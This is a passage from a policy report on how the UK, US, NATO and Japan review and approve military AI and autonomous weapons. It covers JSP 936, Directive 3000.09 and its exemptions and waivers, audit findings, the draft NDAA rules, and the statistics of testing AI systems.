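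Responsibility could easily get lost when the procurement body hands the model over to the RAF. The procurement body's responsible AI officer must make sure that the RAF has proper lines of accountability, and the RAF's officer must understand and accept the risk of using the model. Under JSP 936, different people accept the legal advice, the test evidence and the operating risk, and no single signature on a safety certificate covers them all. An investigator would have to piece their decisions together.

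Six months later, the company retrains the model to recognise a new type of fixed-wing drone. The UK Ministry of Defence requires tests of both existing and new behaviour after such an update, because retraining can cause "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model loses an ability. Suppose the new version finds far more fixed-wing drones, but its detection rate for small quadcopters falls from 95 to 80 per cent. The average detection rate might improve while the base became more vulnerable to the drones it faces most often. If the RAF had set a minimum of 90 per cent for quadcopters, the update would fail.

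An update that passes does not automatically go back to the original approver. The team must repeat the ethical risk assessment only if a material change to the project's scope or outputs suggests that the overall risk has changed. JSP 936 sets no numerical threshold, so the team that wants the update makes the first judgment. A small code change can matter a great deal. If a later release let the jammer respond to an alert by itself, the operator would no longer make that decision, even if the model were unchanged. The RAF would then have to re-examine who controls the system and who is accountable for it.

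### Weapons reviews and software that changes

The ethical risk assessment does not replace a weapons review. The hypothetical drone detector might not need a weapons review if it only alerts an operator. If it aims or fires a gun, it is much harder to treat as separate from the weapon, and the lawyers would need to know how often it mistakes other aircraft for drones.

Article 36 requires a review of a "new" weapon but does not specify how much an existing weapon can change before it counts as new. In its 2006 guide to weapons reviews, the International Committee of the Red Cross advised states to review an existing weapon again if a modification alters its function. This works reasonably well for hardware, where a change such as a new warhead on a missile is obvious. Retraining is harder to judge, because a retrained model can keep the same function but make different mistakes.

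Suppose the retrained detector now controls the gun and mistakes light aircraft for drones more often than the previous version did. Its function is still to find drones, but lawyers should review the gun again because the earlier review may have relied on the old error rate when it concluded that forces could lawfully use the gun near a civilian flight path. The need for a new review would be clearer if the model had also learned to recognise vehicles, since the weapon could then attack a new class of target.

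The most workable approach is probably to approve a weapon within stated limits on its targets, the places where forces may use it and the errors they can tolerate. Engineers would test each new version against those limits, and only a version that exceeded them would count as new and go back to the lawyers. This is a practical rule rather than settled law, and it works only if the original reviewers record the facts their approval depended on.

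British procedure already produces much of the necessary evidence. The operational design domain describes where a system can work, and tests after an update show which behaviours have changed. Projects must also analyse how they divide tasks between people and AI, partly to support legal reviews. But JSP 936 does not require a new weapons review after every retraining. It requires legal advice at the start and at "any relevant stages", so an engineer has to notice when a technical change may have legal consequences.

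A weapon that keeps learning in the field is even harder to review, because reviewers cannot examine its future versions. Armed forces can freeze the model and update it only between missions, which gives testers a fixed version to check. Or they can let it learn within set limits and monitor the results, in which case the lawyers are in effect approving the limits and the monitoring. The first option is slower but easier to defend. Both complicate arms control, because a foreign inspector who saw one version of the software would learn little about the version that replaced it a month later.

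### The American toolkit and what remains of it

The Pentagon took a lighter approach than Britain. In November 2023, its Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) launched a toolkit of online assessments and guides (CDAO, *Responsible AI Toolkit*, 2023), which project teams use voluntarily. Its central part is SHIELD, an assessment named after its six steps: set foundations, hone operationalisations, improve and innovate, evaluate status, log for traceability, and detect through continuous monitoring (DoD, *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*).

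A team answers questions about its project and writes "statements of concern", short factual descriptions of risks. For the drone detector, one might read, "The model has not been tested in fog." The team then plans how to deal with each concern and returns to the list as the product develops. A separate Pentagon guide helps the team find sources of risk, and the assessment links to tools for particular problems. These practices are useful, but because the process is voluntary, an unresolved concern does not by itself oblige anyone to stop the project or send it to a more senior official, as a severe rating does in Britain.

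In September 2025, Johnson (2025), the Pentagon's head of Responsible AI, presented a "Rapid Deployment" version that displays only the most essential questions and filters them by the user's role, so that a programme manager need not answer questions meant for a developer. The presentation carried the slogan "Build Trust, Drive Adoption, Field First". A shorter assessment may well be better if busy teams complete it when they would have ignored a longer one, but an unusual problem may fall outside the essential questions.

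Since the department's change of name, CDAO has presented the toolkit as a way of applying the "DoW AI Ethical Principles". It still calls the toolkit a "minimum viable product", a first version that its makers expect to improve. Users can reach it on systems for public information and for sensitive but unclassified information. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that a Marine Corps respondent told government auditors that Responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment. This is a gap, because software that handles secret intelligence or live targets is likely to run there.

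The AI office that produced the toolkit also still exists, but with less standing than before. GAO reports that in August 2025 the department placed it under the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering; it had previously reported directly to the Deputy Secretary. Most authorised posts in its Responsible AI Division are vacant and unlikely to be filled during the restructuring. A working council that coordinates responsible AI across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. It has resumed meeting, but has no charter defining its responsibilities or how often it should meet.

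The department's 2022 plan for putting Responsible AI into practice also set out 64 pieces of work, and Bot Mutiny reports that the department had not completed 29 of them by April 2026. So a conscientious programme manager can still use the American procedure in 2026, but it is a voluntary toolkit with a depleted staff.

### Certification in NATO and risk classes in Japan

NATO created its Data and AI Review Board in 2022 to help allies put the alliance's principles into practice. In February 2023 the board began work on a certification standard that would let companies and public bodies check new AI projects against those principles, aiming to finish by the end of that year. The board was still developing the standard when Britain published JSP 936 in November 2024, so allies could not yet certify systems against it. A finished standard would bind only the allies that adopted it.

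Until allies share a standard, each has to judge the others' systems for itself. Under JSP 936, a British responsible AI officer must be satisfied that foreign-made AI meets British policy before the ministry uses it, and the checks include a statement of ethical assurance. The rule is looser when Britain shares its own AI, since the officer "should" be satisfied, as far as possible, that the partner will use it in line with British policy. The checks on foreign-made AI give an ally that wants to sell software to the RAF a reason to disclose test evidence. A rival has no such reason, and Britain would have little means of demanding it.

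Japan's defence ministry starts earlier, at the research and development stage. Its 2025 guidelines classify projects as high or low risk according to how much the AI affects the equipment's destructive capability. A detector that only alerts an operator would probably count as low risk, and one that chose targets for a gun as high risk.

High-risk projects go through a legal and policy review of whether the equipment could comply with international and domestic law and whether humans would remain suitably involved. If a project fails this review, development should not go ahead. The next step is a technical review, which covers matters such as reliability, safety and whether operators can understand the system.

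The Japanese method bases the class on what the AI does, so a team has less room than under the British method to lower it by promising good safeguards. But the Japanese method is cruder, since a well-tested targeting aid and a carelessly built one start in the same class. The guidelines also focus on research and development, so they do less to control a commercial model that the ministry buys and then updates. Neither NATO nor Japan appears to have published figures on how often its procedure has changed or stopped a project.

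### What audits have found

American auditors have examined offices and procedures more than the behaviour of AI systems. In early 2025, the Pentagon's inspector general (DoD OIG) found in its *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* that the office was overdue in producing both an AI policy and a plan for carrying out the department's AI strategy. DoD OIG said the delay left the rest of the department unclear about the office's responsibilities and caused confusion with the Chief Information Officer, who runs the department's information technology. It made two recommendations, and the department had already completed one and accepted the other.

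Between June and August 2025, GAO asked ten parts of the Pentagon, including the five armed services and several agencies, about one AI project each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that nine of the ten had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to do so. Six had identified operational risks in their project, and four had not. Seven expected to monitor the system's outputs continuously after deployment, and three did not know whether anyone would.

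The answers about monitoring are the most worrying, because many of the other safeguards depend on monitoring. A unit that does not monitor its drone detector may not notice that performance has fallen, and so has no reason to retest or withdraw it. The ten cases are few compared with the 378 AI uses the Pentagon had counted by February 2026, according to GAO. The survey ended five months before Hegseth's January 2026 strategy, so the strategy cannot have caused the gaps the survey found.

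Buying AI from companies adds a further difficulty. According to Bot Mutiny, an Air Force respondent told GAO that suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. In a separate audit, GAO found that defence officials were not prepared to collect lessons from AI purchases because department policy did not require it. A team that negotiated good terms for testing or data rights might therefore never pass them on to the next team.

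GAO recommended that the Pentagon give the working council a charter and deal with the staffing shortage. The Pentagon agreed to both by email. GAO had earlier asked it for a timeline for fully defining and identifying its AI workforce. In 2024 the Pentagon planned to code the relevant jobs by September 2026 if it received more money, but by September 2025 it had given GAO no further information.

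Britain has had less outside scrutiny of compliance, and neither of two parliamentary inquiries could test whether projects were following the new directive, JSP 936. A House of Lords committee on AI in weapon systems reported in December 2023, 11 months before the directive was published, that the government had not lived up to its aspiration to be "ambitious, safe, responsible". The House of Commons Defence Committee reported in January 2025, only two months after publication, and concentrated on whether Britain had enough AI capacity and expertise.

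The fullest official account of how the UK Ministry of Defence uses responsible AI procedures is its own, from October 2025. It draws on statements from the ministry's responsible AI officers, so it is closer to a self-assessment than an audit, though it is fairly candid. The ministry describes its use of the procedures as at a "formative stage" and names the shortage of qualified staff as the most significant challenge across all the statements. Over half of its organisations had introduced ethics guidance and training. Some also reported inconsistent contract terms and suppliers of uneven quality, which would make bought-in models harder to check.

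Officials had expected some of these costs. The Army and the Submarine Delivery Agency had begun applying a draft of the directive by May 2024. The UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024) note that responsible AI "is not free" and needs money for training, skills and technical assurance. In *AI Assurance in UK Defence*, Cockburn and Farrow (2026) later reviewed the directive's requirements and found practical difficulties in implementing them.

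Even simple requirements can be hard to check centrally. JSP 936 requires documents and images made with AI to be labelled as such. Thomas (2026), in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*, reported that the ministry keeps no central record of AI use in its policy documents and leaves individual staff to verify what the AI produces. Even if staff are labelling their work correctly, the ministry would struggle to prove it.

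Critics outside government want stronger controls. Cole and Wilkinson (2026) argue for them in *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, as a new government pushes for faster adoption. Overton (2026) objects to weak safeguards, secrecy and dependence on private contractors in *Britain's military AI revolution*, written for the campaign group Action on Armed Violence. The ministry could answer part of the complaint about secrecy, without revealing how any weapon works, by publishing how many projects it has assessed, referred to senior officials or ministers, and halted. Its 2025 account gives none of these figures, so even a close ally cannot tell whether the power to stop a project has ever been used.

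## United States approval of autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's procedure for approving autonomous weapons is mandatory, unlike its toolkit for responsible AI. Directive 3000.09 requires approval from three senior officials before some of these weapons enter development, and from three senior officials again before troops use them. The directive exempts several kinds of autonomous weapon from this review, and the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive it for the rest. The latest known public version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023).

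### What the directive covers

The directive applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons from design to use in combat. It covers lethal and non-lethal force, including explosives and jamming.

The US directive on autonomous weapons excludes seven kinds of system: cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, mines, unexploded ordnance, and anything that is not a weapon system. Some of these exclusions are uncontroversial, since an unguided shell has no autonomy to review, but others are harder to justify. A mine explodes without further human decision, so it arguably fits the American definition of an autonomous weapon, although separate rules govern it. The directive also would not require a review of malicious code that could spread through an enemy's power grid and select which machines to disable.

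The directive excludes systems that are not weapons, so it does not cover most decision-support software, including tools that recommend targets. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the directive does not cover the use of AI or specific protocols for testing it. This is fair for software such as Maven, but not for AI inside a weapon. The 2023 text requires tests to verify that such AI is robust, and directs developers to design it to withstand attempts to deceive it.

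The directive classifies the weapons it covers mainly by whether an operator has selected the target. The target can be a single object or a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but a model of tank does not count as a specific target group. A drone is therefore semi-autonomous if an operator sends it against the tank column crossing a certain bridge, and autonomous if the operator sends it to destroy any tank of a given model.

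Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous can also depend on tactics. Some missiles switch on their seekers only after launch and home in on whatever they detect. The Department of Defense counts them as semi-autonomous if crews use procedures that maximize the chance that the seeker will find only the chosen target. A badly trained crew might hit something else with the same missile, but it would still be classed as semi-autonomous.

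### Judgment without a human in the loop

American policy does not require a person to approve each attack, though people often say it requires this kind of "human in the loop". The phrase does not appear in the directive's policy provisions or definitions, and much of the text explains how to gain approval for weapons that attack without a further human decision. A sound decision to launch can satisfy the directive's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment".

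The directive requires the weapon, once launched, to complete its attacks within a time and area consistent with the intentions of its commander and operator. If it cannot, it must break off or get further input from an operator.

The directive does not define "appropriate". This flexibility is useful because a gun that shoots down missiles over open sea needs less supervision than a drone that hunts vehicles near a town. But it also makes violations hard to identify, even for an official with access to all the evidence. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation raised this problem with Congress in its *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), and objected that the Pentagon can rewrite the directive at any time without a vote. It asked Congress to require meaningful human oversight of any AI-enabled system involved in lethal force, which would cover the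 targeting software that the directive leaves out.

### Who must approve a weapon

Four kinds of weapon do not need senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously;
- autonomous weapons that defend occupied bases or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft against objects such as missiles, under an operator's supervision, when attacks are very fast or numerous;
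- supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels against objects;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects.

Supervision here means that an operator can stop the weapon before it does unacceptable damage, but does not have to approve each shot.

Exempt weapons must still meet the directive's standards for design, testing and legal review and go through the Pentagon's ordinary approval process. The directive also calls for a written record of why a weapon is exempt, before development and again before fielding. An Autonomous Weapon System Working Group advises on whether a weapon needs review, but only if a service or agency asks. As with Britain's risk ratings, the organisation that wants the system is the first to judge how much scrutiny it needs.

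Every other autonomous weapon needs two rounds of approval.

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Human judgment | The design allows for it | The system, training and doctrine have demonstrated it |
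| Limits on attacks | The design respects the intended time and area and accounts for risks to non-targets | No separate item |
| Failures | The design minimises their probability and consequences | Safeguards are in place, with monitoring for changes in conditions, data and use |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have assessed performance in realistic conditions and shown that the weapon can be reprogrammed quickly |
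| Operators | No separate item | They have adequate training and understandable controls |
| AI principles | Plans exist to follow them | Deployment and use will be consistent with them |
| Law | Preliminary legal review complete | Legal review complete |

The first round comes fairly late. For the largest programmes, formal development starts at "Milestone B", the decision to begin engineering a product for production. For others, it starts after the preliminary design review. A team may therefore research an autonomous weapon and build early prototypes without any of these signatures. The second round is harder to avoid because "fielding" includes using a prototype in operations, though not trying it out in an exercise.

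The three officials who approve a weapon have no numerical standard to judge it by. Before development, they check that the planned tests will be demanding enough given the harm an unintended attack could do. The under secretary for research and engineering is supposed to oversee work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but the directive contains none. Its glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still accomplishing the mission. This is realistic, since any weapon that is fired can hit the wrong target, but it leaves the officials to decide how many mistakes are acceptable.

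A modified weapon must go through both rounds of review again if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the original approval no longer covers it. This rule is more specific than Article 36's duty to review "new" weapons.

### Three invented weapons

The 2023 directive includes a flowchart that takes officials through these rules. Three hypothetical weapons would come out of it quite differently.

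One example of a weapon exempt from senior review is a gun on a crewed frigate that tracks and shoots down incoming anti-ship missiles while a sailor watches and can stop it. The gun is an autonomous weapon because, once the crew has switched it on, it selects and engages targets without further help. It is exempt because it is supervised, defends a crewed ship and fires at objects. The Navy would still record the reason for the exemption and put the gun through legal review, testing and the usual approvals. The exemption would no longer apply if the Navy also wanted the gun to pick out enemy swimmers near the hull, because the gun would then be selecting people.

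The Army wants a loitering munition that circles over a ten-kilometre square for up to an hour, looks for one model of enemy rocket launcher and attacks any it finds. An operator chooses the area and the model, but a model is not a specific target group, so the munition is autonomous. It is also an offensive weapon, so the defensive exemptions would not cover it even if it had an abort button.

The Army must therefore obtain both approvals. In the first round, officials would need to know what the munition does when the hour runs out and how its design protects civilian lorries that resemble launchers. In the second, they would check that the munition had been tested realistically, including against decoys and jamming, and that its operators understood its limits. If the officials were satisfied, the munition could enter service and kill a launcher's crew without anyone approving that particular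 attack. If the Army later retrained it to attack supply trucks as well, the new version would probably need both approvals again.

The third weapon is a small attack drone. Its operator marks one tank on a video screen and orders an attack. The enemy jams the radio link, but the drone follows the tank behind some trees and hits it. Because the operator chose the target, the drone is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review, even though software completed the attack alone.

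If the manufacturer then adds a mode in which a drone that loses track of its target tank looks for another one, the drone becomes an autonomous weapon and needs both approvals, even if most crews never use the mode. Under the directive, American commanders need approval before they use or modify a weapon in a way that takes it outside an exemption. But, as with Anduril's Altius, an outsider could not tell which version the drone was by looking at it.

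### What changed in 2023

The directive grew from 15 pages in 2012 to 24 in 2023. Experts interviewed by Breaking Defense found the longer version helpful because it clarified the rules without adding major new limits. A comparison with the 2012 version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, largely supports their view, but also shows that the Pentagon tightened some rules and loosened others.

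The 2023 text is stricter in some ways. It limits the area of an attack as well as its duration, and requires the design to account for risks to people and things that are not targets. It also adds requirements to monitor weapons after fielding, to be able to correct their behaviour quickly, and to review them again if they are substantially modified. It defines "specific target group" for the first time. Without that definition, a developer could have avoided review by arguing that "enemy tanks" was a group an operator had selected.

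The exemptions, however, became broader. In 2012 the exemption for supervised defensive weapons covered only those defending crewed bases or carried on crewed platforms. The 2023 version also covers networked defences located away from what they protect, and weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. An autonomous gun on a drone ship would have needed senior review under the old text but may not need it now. The change is understandable for a navy that is acquiring drone ships, but it means that exempt weapons may fire where no American is present.

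The Pentagon also replaced "human operator" with "operator" throughout the definitions. This does not allow one machine to supervise another, because the 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person. The Pentagon dropped a sentence that barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from picking new targets after losing communications. The definitions now cover much of what that sentence did, because a drone designed to do this would count as autonomous.

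Critics and officials disagreed about the purpose of the revision. Klare (2023) wrote in *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment* that it seemed designed to make it easier to add such weapons to the arsenal. Michael Horowitz, who then headed the Pentagon office responsible for the policy, called the revision "not a major policy change" (Breaking Defense, 2023). He said one aim was to clarify the language so that people inside and outside the Pentagon would understand it the same way.

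Human Rights Watch has found both versions of the directive inadequate. In 2013 it welcomed the first as effectively a moratorium on lethal autonomous weapons, but objected that the restraint was temporary and that senior officials could waive it. It wants a treaty that requires meaningful human control and prohibits autonomous weapons that target people. Horowitz replies, in substance, that the directive sets requirements that weapons must meet and was never meant to prohibit them.

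Horowitz is right that the 2012 directive allowed officials to approve lethal autonomous weapons from the day it took effect, so calling it a "moratorium" overstated its limits. But this supports the core of Human Rights Watch's objection. If the policy prohibits nothing, the restraint it provides depends on the judgment of the few officials who can approve these weapons, and foreign governments have no say in who those officials are.

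### Waivers and what Congress is told

In cases of "urgent military need", any one of the four officials who take part in the reviews may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the reviews. The waiver clause does not define urgency, set an expiry date or require a review afterwards. The 2012 version listed the three approving officials with "and", which may have meant that all three had to ask.

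The 2012 text also said that a waiver could not remove the requirement for a legal review. The Department of Defense omitted that exception in 2023, but a separate provision, which the waiver clause does not cover, still requires the armed services and defence agencies to carry out legal reviews. The clause does not cover the rules on testing and human judgment either. A waiver therefore removes the senior officials' check that a service has done this work, but the service must still do it. For a weapon rushed into a war, that check may be the only one by people outside the service that wants the weapon.

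Almost nothing is public about how the Pentagon has used the procedure. The directive does not require it to disclose approvals, refusals or waivers, and there is no known public list of the weapons it has reviewed. The lack of a list could mean either that few weapons have needed review, because the exemptions cover most of what the armed forces buy, or that the results are secret.

Congress's defence committees must be notified of waivers and of changes to the directive. A statute enacted in December 2024 also requires that they receive regular reports through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. These requirements make it harder for the Pentagon to conceal a waiver from the legislators who control its budget. But the committees can receive this information in secret, so it may do nothing to reassure allies, let alone rivals.

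### The revision due in September 2026

The update that NSPM-11 ordered was due by 3 September, but no public text of a revised directive is known as of early December. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have issued a new version without publishing it. Nobody outside the government can establish what the revision changes, so the 2023 version remains the best public guide to the rules.

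The delay matters because people wanted very different things from the update. Just Security argued in July that the definitions needed updating rather than an overhaul, even though people could not agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. CSIS wanted the definition to cover software that selects targets. Similarly, a version of the annual defence bill from members of the House Armed Services Committee would have the Pentagon extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told the magazine that this would be a "big change".

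The 2023 directive regulates weapons that act without a person's decision, and the House proposal would extend it to software that shapes people's decisions. A commander who approves fifty computer-generated targets in an hour is formally in the loop for all of them, but the directive doesn't require anyone to submit the software to senior officials for approval. Hegseth's January strategy treats approvals as possible barriers to speed, however, so the revision of the directive could also narrow the review.

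A published revision might not last long either, because NSPM-11 orders a review of the directive every year. The stated purpose, to keep up with the technology, is sensible for the Pentagon. But an ally deciding whether to buy compatible weapons has to consider that the American rules could change several times before the weapons arrive.

### The Senate's draft rules

The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to make the rules more durable by writing them into its version of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2027, which it finished marking up on 10 June. The text mostly follows a bill that two Democratic senators, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, had introduced two days earlier, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. Liang describes the text as largely endorsing lethal autonomous weapons. In it, the committee also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy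 and AI.

The draft would turn the directive's review process into law and spell out what human judgment requires. A weapon would have to:

- allow human operators to supervise it;
- include a way to intervene or end an attack;
- have fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control;
- give its controllers adequate monitoring data;
- keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets;
- comply with international law, the rules of engagement and Pentagon policy.

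Some of these requirements go further than the directive. The 2023 text requires clear procedures for switching a weapon's functions on and off, but it allows senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon that no one can supervise after launch. The hypothetical loitering munition would satisfy the directive even beyond radio range if it stayed within its assigned area and time limit. It might fail under the Senate's draft, because nobody could supervise it or take manual control at that distance. How strictly the rule applied would depend on the final wording and on any waivers. This matters in practice because armed forces want autonomy partly so that weapons can keep operating when enemy jamming cuts the link needed for supervision.

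Requiring records of target selection would help investigators determine, after a mistaken strike, whether the software misread an image or an operator set the wrong area. The draft would also create a repository of incidents and ban AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. The Pentagon's test office would have to check that weapons work as expected against an enemy that adapts, even though the administration had proposed cutting that office's budget by two thirds.

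Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, welcomed the various Senate proposals as an attempt to regulate but saw important gaps in the protection of civilians. The House committee's bill was less detailed than the Senate's on autonomous weapons. It directed the Pentagon to consider many of the same issues when updating the directive but left more of them for the department to decide.

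The Senate's rules were not law by 8 December 2026. On that day the chairman and the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text that drew on the committee's bill and the bill the House passed on 22 July. Their announcement did not mention the rules on autonomous weapons, so it does not show whether the negotiators kept, weakened or dropped them. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that both chambers had released versions that day and still had differences to resolve.

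Other parts of the House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would encourage the use of autonomy. They cover autonomy requirements for uncrewed surface vessels and standards for autonomous defences that physically destroy small drones. These drone defences would often qualify for the directive's defensive exemptions, provided an operator could stop them. Congress can therefore promote and regulate autonomous weapons in the same bill without contradicting itself, but only if the rules stay in the bill along with the purchases.

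### A new command with a deadline

The Pentagon is also building an organisation to use these weapons on a much larger scale. Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September to bring together the military's drone operations, according to *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command* (Novelly, 2026) had reported in June that the Senate committee's bill would create a similar command under a four-star general. Each armed service will also set up its own component, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026).

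A team called Project Agincourt has a year to set up the Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026) obtained the one-page timetable that the team's leaders issued on 30 November, and reported it in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The team was to send implementation guidance to the armed forces by 4 December and consult Congress on the command's legal powers by the end of December. The Pentagon will send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and the command is due to reach initial operational capability by 1 October 2027.

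None of the milestones Vincent lists concerns the review of autonomous weapons, and the 2023 directive sets no deadline for completing these reviews. The command could meet its schedule without breaking the rules. Many of its drones will presumably be unarmed or attack only targets that an operator has chosen, and these do not need senior review. A new offensive weapon that chose its own targets would need both rounds of approval unless officials had already approved it. If either review were delayed in the summer of 2027, the command could wait, field the weapon without its autonomous mode, or ask for a waiver. The October deadline makes waiting the least attractive choice, although meeting a deadline that the Pentagon set for itself is hardly the urgent military need that would justify a waiver.

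Hegseth wants Autonomous Warfare Command to have "service-like authorities", which could include buying its own equipment. A new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress, but according to the November memo, the defence secretary can delegate available powers if Congress does not pass legislation. The 2023 directive gives most combatant commanders duties only for using autonomous weapons. It makes the armed services, the defence agencies and one combatant command, Special Operations Command, responsible for testing the weapons, arranging legal reviews and submitting them for senior approval. Special Operations Command develops and buys some of its own equipment. If Autonomous Warfare Command starts buying weapons too, the revised directive will have to give it the same duties, or it will be unclear who must send its weapons for review.

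## Testing AI systems before and after they are fielded

Officials who approve American autonomous weapons have no numerical standard for judging them, so they rely heavily on test evidence. Tests can provide a good deal of it, but demonstrating a low failure rate takes more trials than most people expect, and the result holds only for conditions like those of the trials.

### From stored images to use in war

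The Pentagon divides testing before fielding into two phases. In developmental testing, engineers check whether a product meets its technical requirements and find out where it breaks. In operational testing, ordinary troops use it in realistic conditions to see whether it helps them do their job. This sequence suits a tank or an aircraft, whose design changes slowly. For AI, Pomales and Charnetzki urge the Pentagon in *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems* (2025) to stop treating testing as a single event and make it a process that starts at the beginning of a system's life.

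The table follows a hypothetical drone whose software recognises tanks in video and alerts an operator.

| Stage | What testers do | What they measure | What they can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model test | Run the software on images kept out of its training | Missed tanks, false alarms | Faults in the camera, radio or map |
| Integration test | Run the software on the actual drone | Delays, wrong coordinates, behaviour when the link fails | Mistakes by tired or hurried operators |
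| Operator trial | Have ordinary troops fly realistic missions | How often crew and software together reach the right decision, and how fast | Tricks that an enemy would try |
| Adversarial trial | Let a skilled opposing team attack the system and change its methods | How much effort it takes to fool the system, and whether the crew notices | Conditions and enemies that nobody foresaw |
| Monitoring | Check a sample of results from real missions | Changes in error rates, conditions and use | Errors that nobody can confirm afterwards |

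Testers call images kept out of training "held-out" data, and they should also withhold these images from the company that built the model. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) applies this idea to civilian AI. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the agency grades models on exclusive data.

A good score on held-out data can mislead if targets are rarer in the field than in the test set. Suppose a drone's software detects 95 per cent of tanks and wrongly flags 5 per cent of other vehicles. On a test set that is half tanks, 95 per cent of its alerts are correct. If the drone then flies over a region where only one vehicle in a hundred is a tank, out of 10,000 vehicles it correctly flags 95 tanks and wrongly flags 495 other vehicles, so about five alerts in six are false. The software's error rates are the same as in the laboratory, but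 an operator who still expected 95 per cent of alerts to be correct would be badly wrong.

Monitoring is hard because someone has to compare the system's results with what was really there. If the failure rate doubled from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000, a unit would need to check several thousand results to reliably tell the increase from chance, and few units will do this by hand.

### What a clean run of trials can prove

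Suppose a system fails with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent. Its chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. After *n* trials without a failure, testers can find the highest *p* that would still give such a run a 5 per cent chance by solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*, so *p* is roughly 3/*n*. This is the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate.

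| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on failure rate | Failures this would allow in 13,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 1,300 |
| 300 | 1% | 130 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 13 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | about 1 |

The bound is an upper limit on the system's failure rate, not an estimate of it. A missile that passes 30 trials may be excellent, but the trials alone cannot rule out a failure rate of one in ten.

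Showing that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, the total rises to about 4,700 trials. Even a system that fails only once in 2,000 uses, half the allowed rate, has just a 22 per cent chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure.

Although a laboratory can run 3,000 images through a model in minutes, no armed force will fire 3,000 missiles to test a seeker. Testers can make up for much of the missing live data with simulation, provided they run enough live trials to show that the simulator resembles reality. They can also reduce the number of trials by combining evidence from related tests, using a statistical model of how conditions such as range and visibility affect performance. To do this, they must assume that performance changes smoothly between the conditions tested. That assumption is less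 safe for neural networks, because a small change in the image sometimes produces a large change in the output.

Testing on many similar examples can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Three thousand video frames of one tank, filmed on one flight, are much closer to a single trial than to 3,000, because whatever helped the software succeed on one frame probably helped it on the next. A supplier's count of "test cases" means little unless the supplier also reports how many separate vehicles, places and days they came from.

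### Weather, deception and updates

The failure rate measured in trials depends heavily on the conditions in which they are held. A system might fail once in 10,000 uses in clear weather and once in 50 in fog. If testers run 1 per cent of their trials in fog, the overall failure rate is about three in 10,000. In a campaign where half the days are foggy, the same software fails about once in 100 uses, more than thirty times as often.

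Establishing a separate bound for each set of conditions would require many trials. Four kinds of weather, three kinds of terrain, three times of day, and jamming either on or off make 72 combinations, so at 3,000 failure-free trials each, testers would need 216,000 trials. The Department of Defense's web page *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* says that comprehensive testing "has become challenging" for many AI components.

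A model trained on varied data can still fail in conditions where it was not tested. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, describe a weapon whose developers train it on many landscapes but test it only in temperate Europe. Each adjustment they make to improve its test results may worsen its performance in the tropics, even though its training covered them, and nobody would notice until it was used there. The example is hypothetical, but overfitting to test conditions is a familiar problem in civilian machine learning.

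The 3/*n* bound also does not hold when an enemy uses deception. It assumes that trials are a fair sample of what the system will meet, whereas an enemy looks for the rare case in which the system fails and then repeats it. A recogniser that errs on one image in 10,000 could fail every time against a particular pattern of paint. Adversarial testing is therefore more a search for failures than an estimate of how often they occur. The useful results are how long a skilled team took to defeat the system, what the team knew about it, and whether the same trick worked again after a repair.

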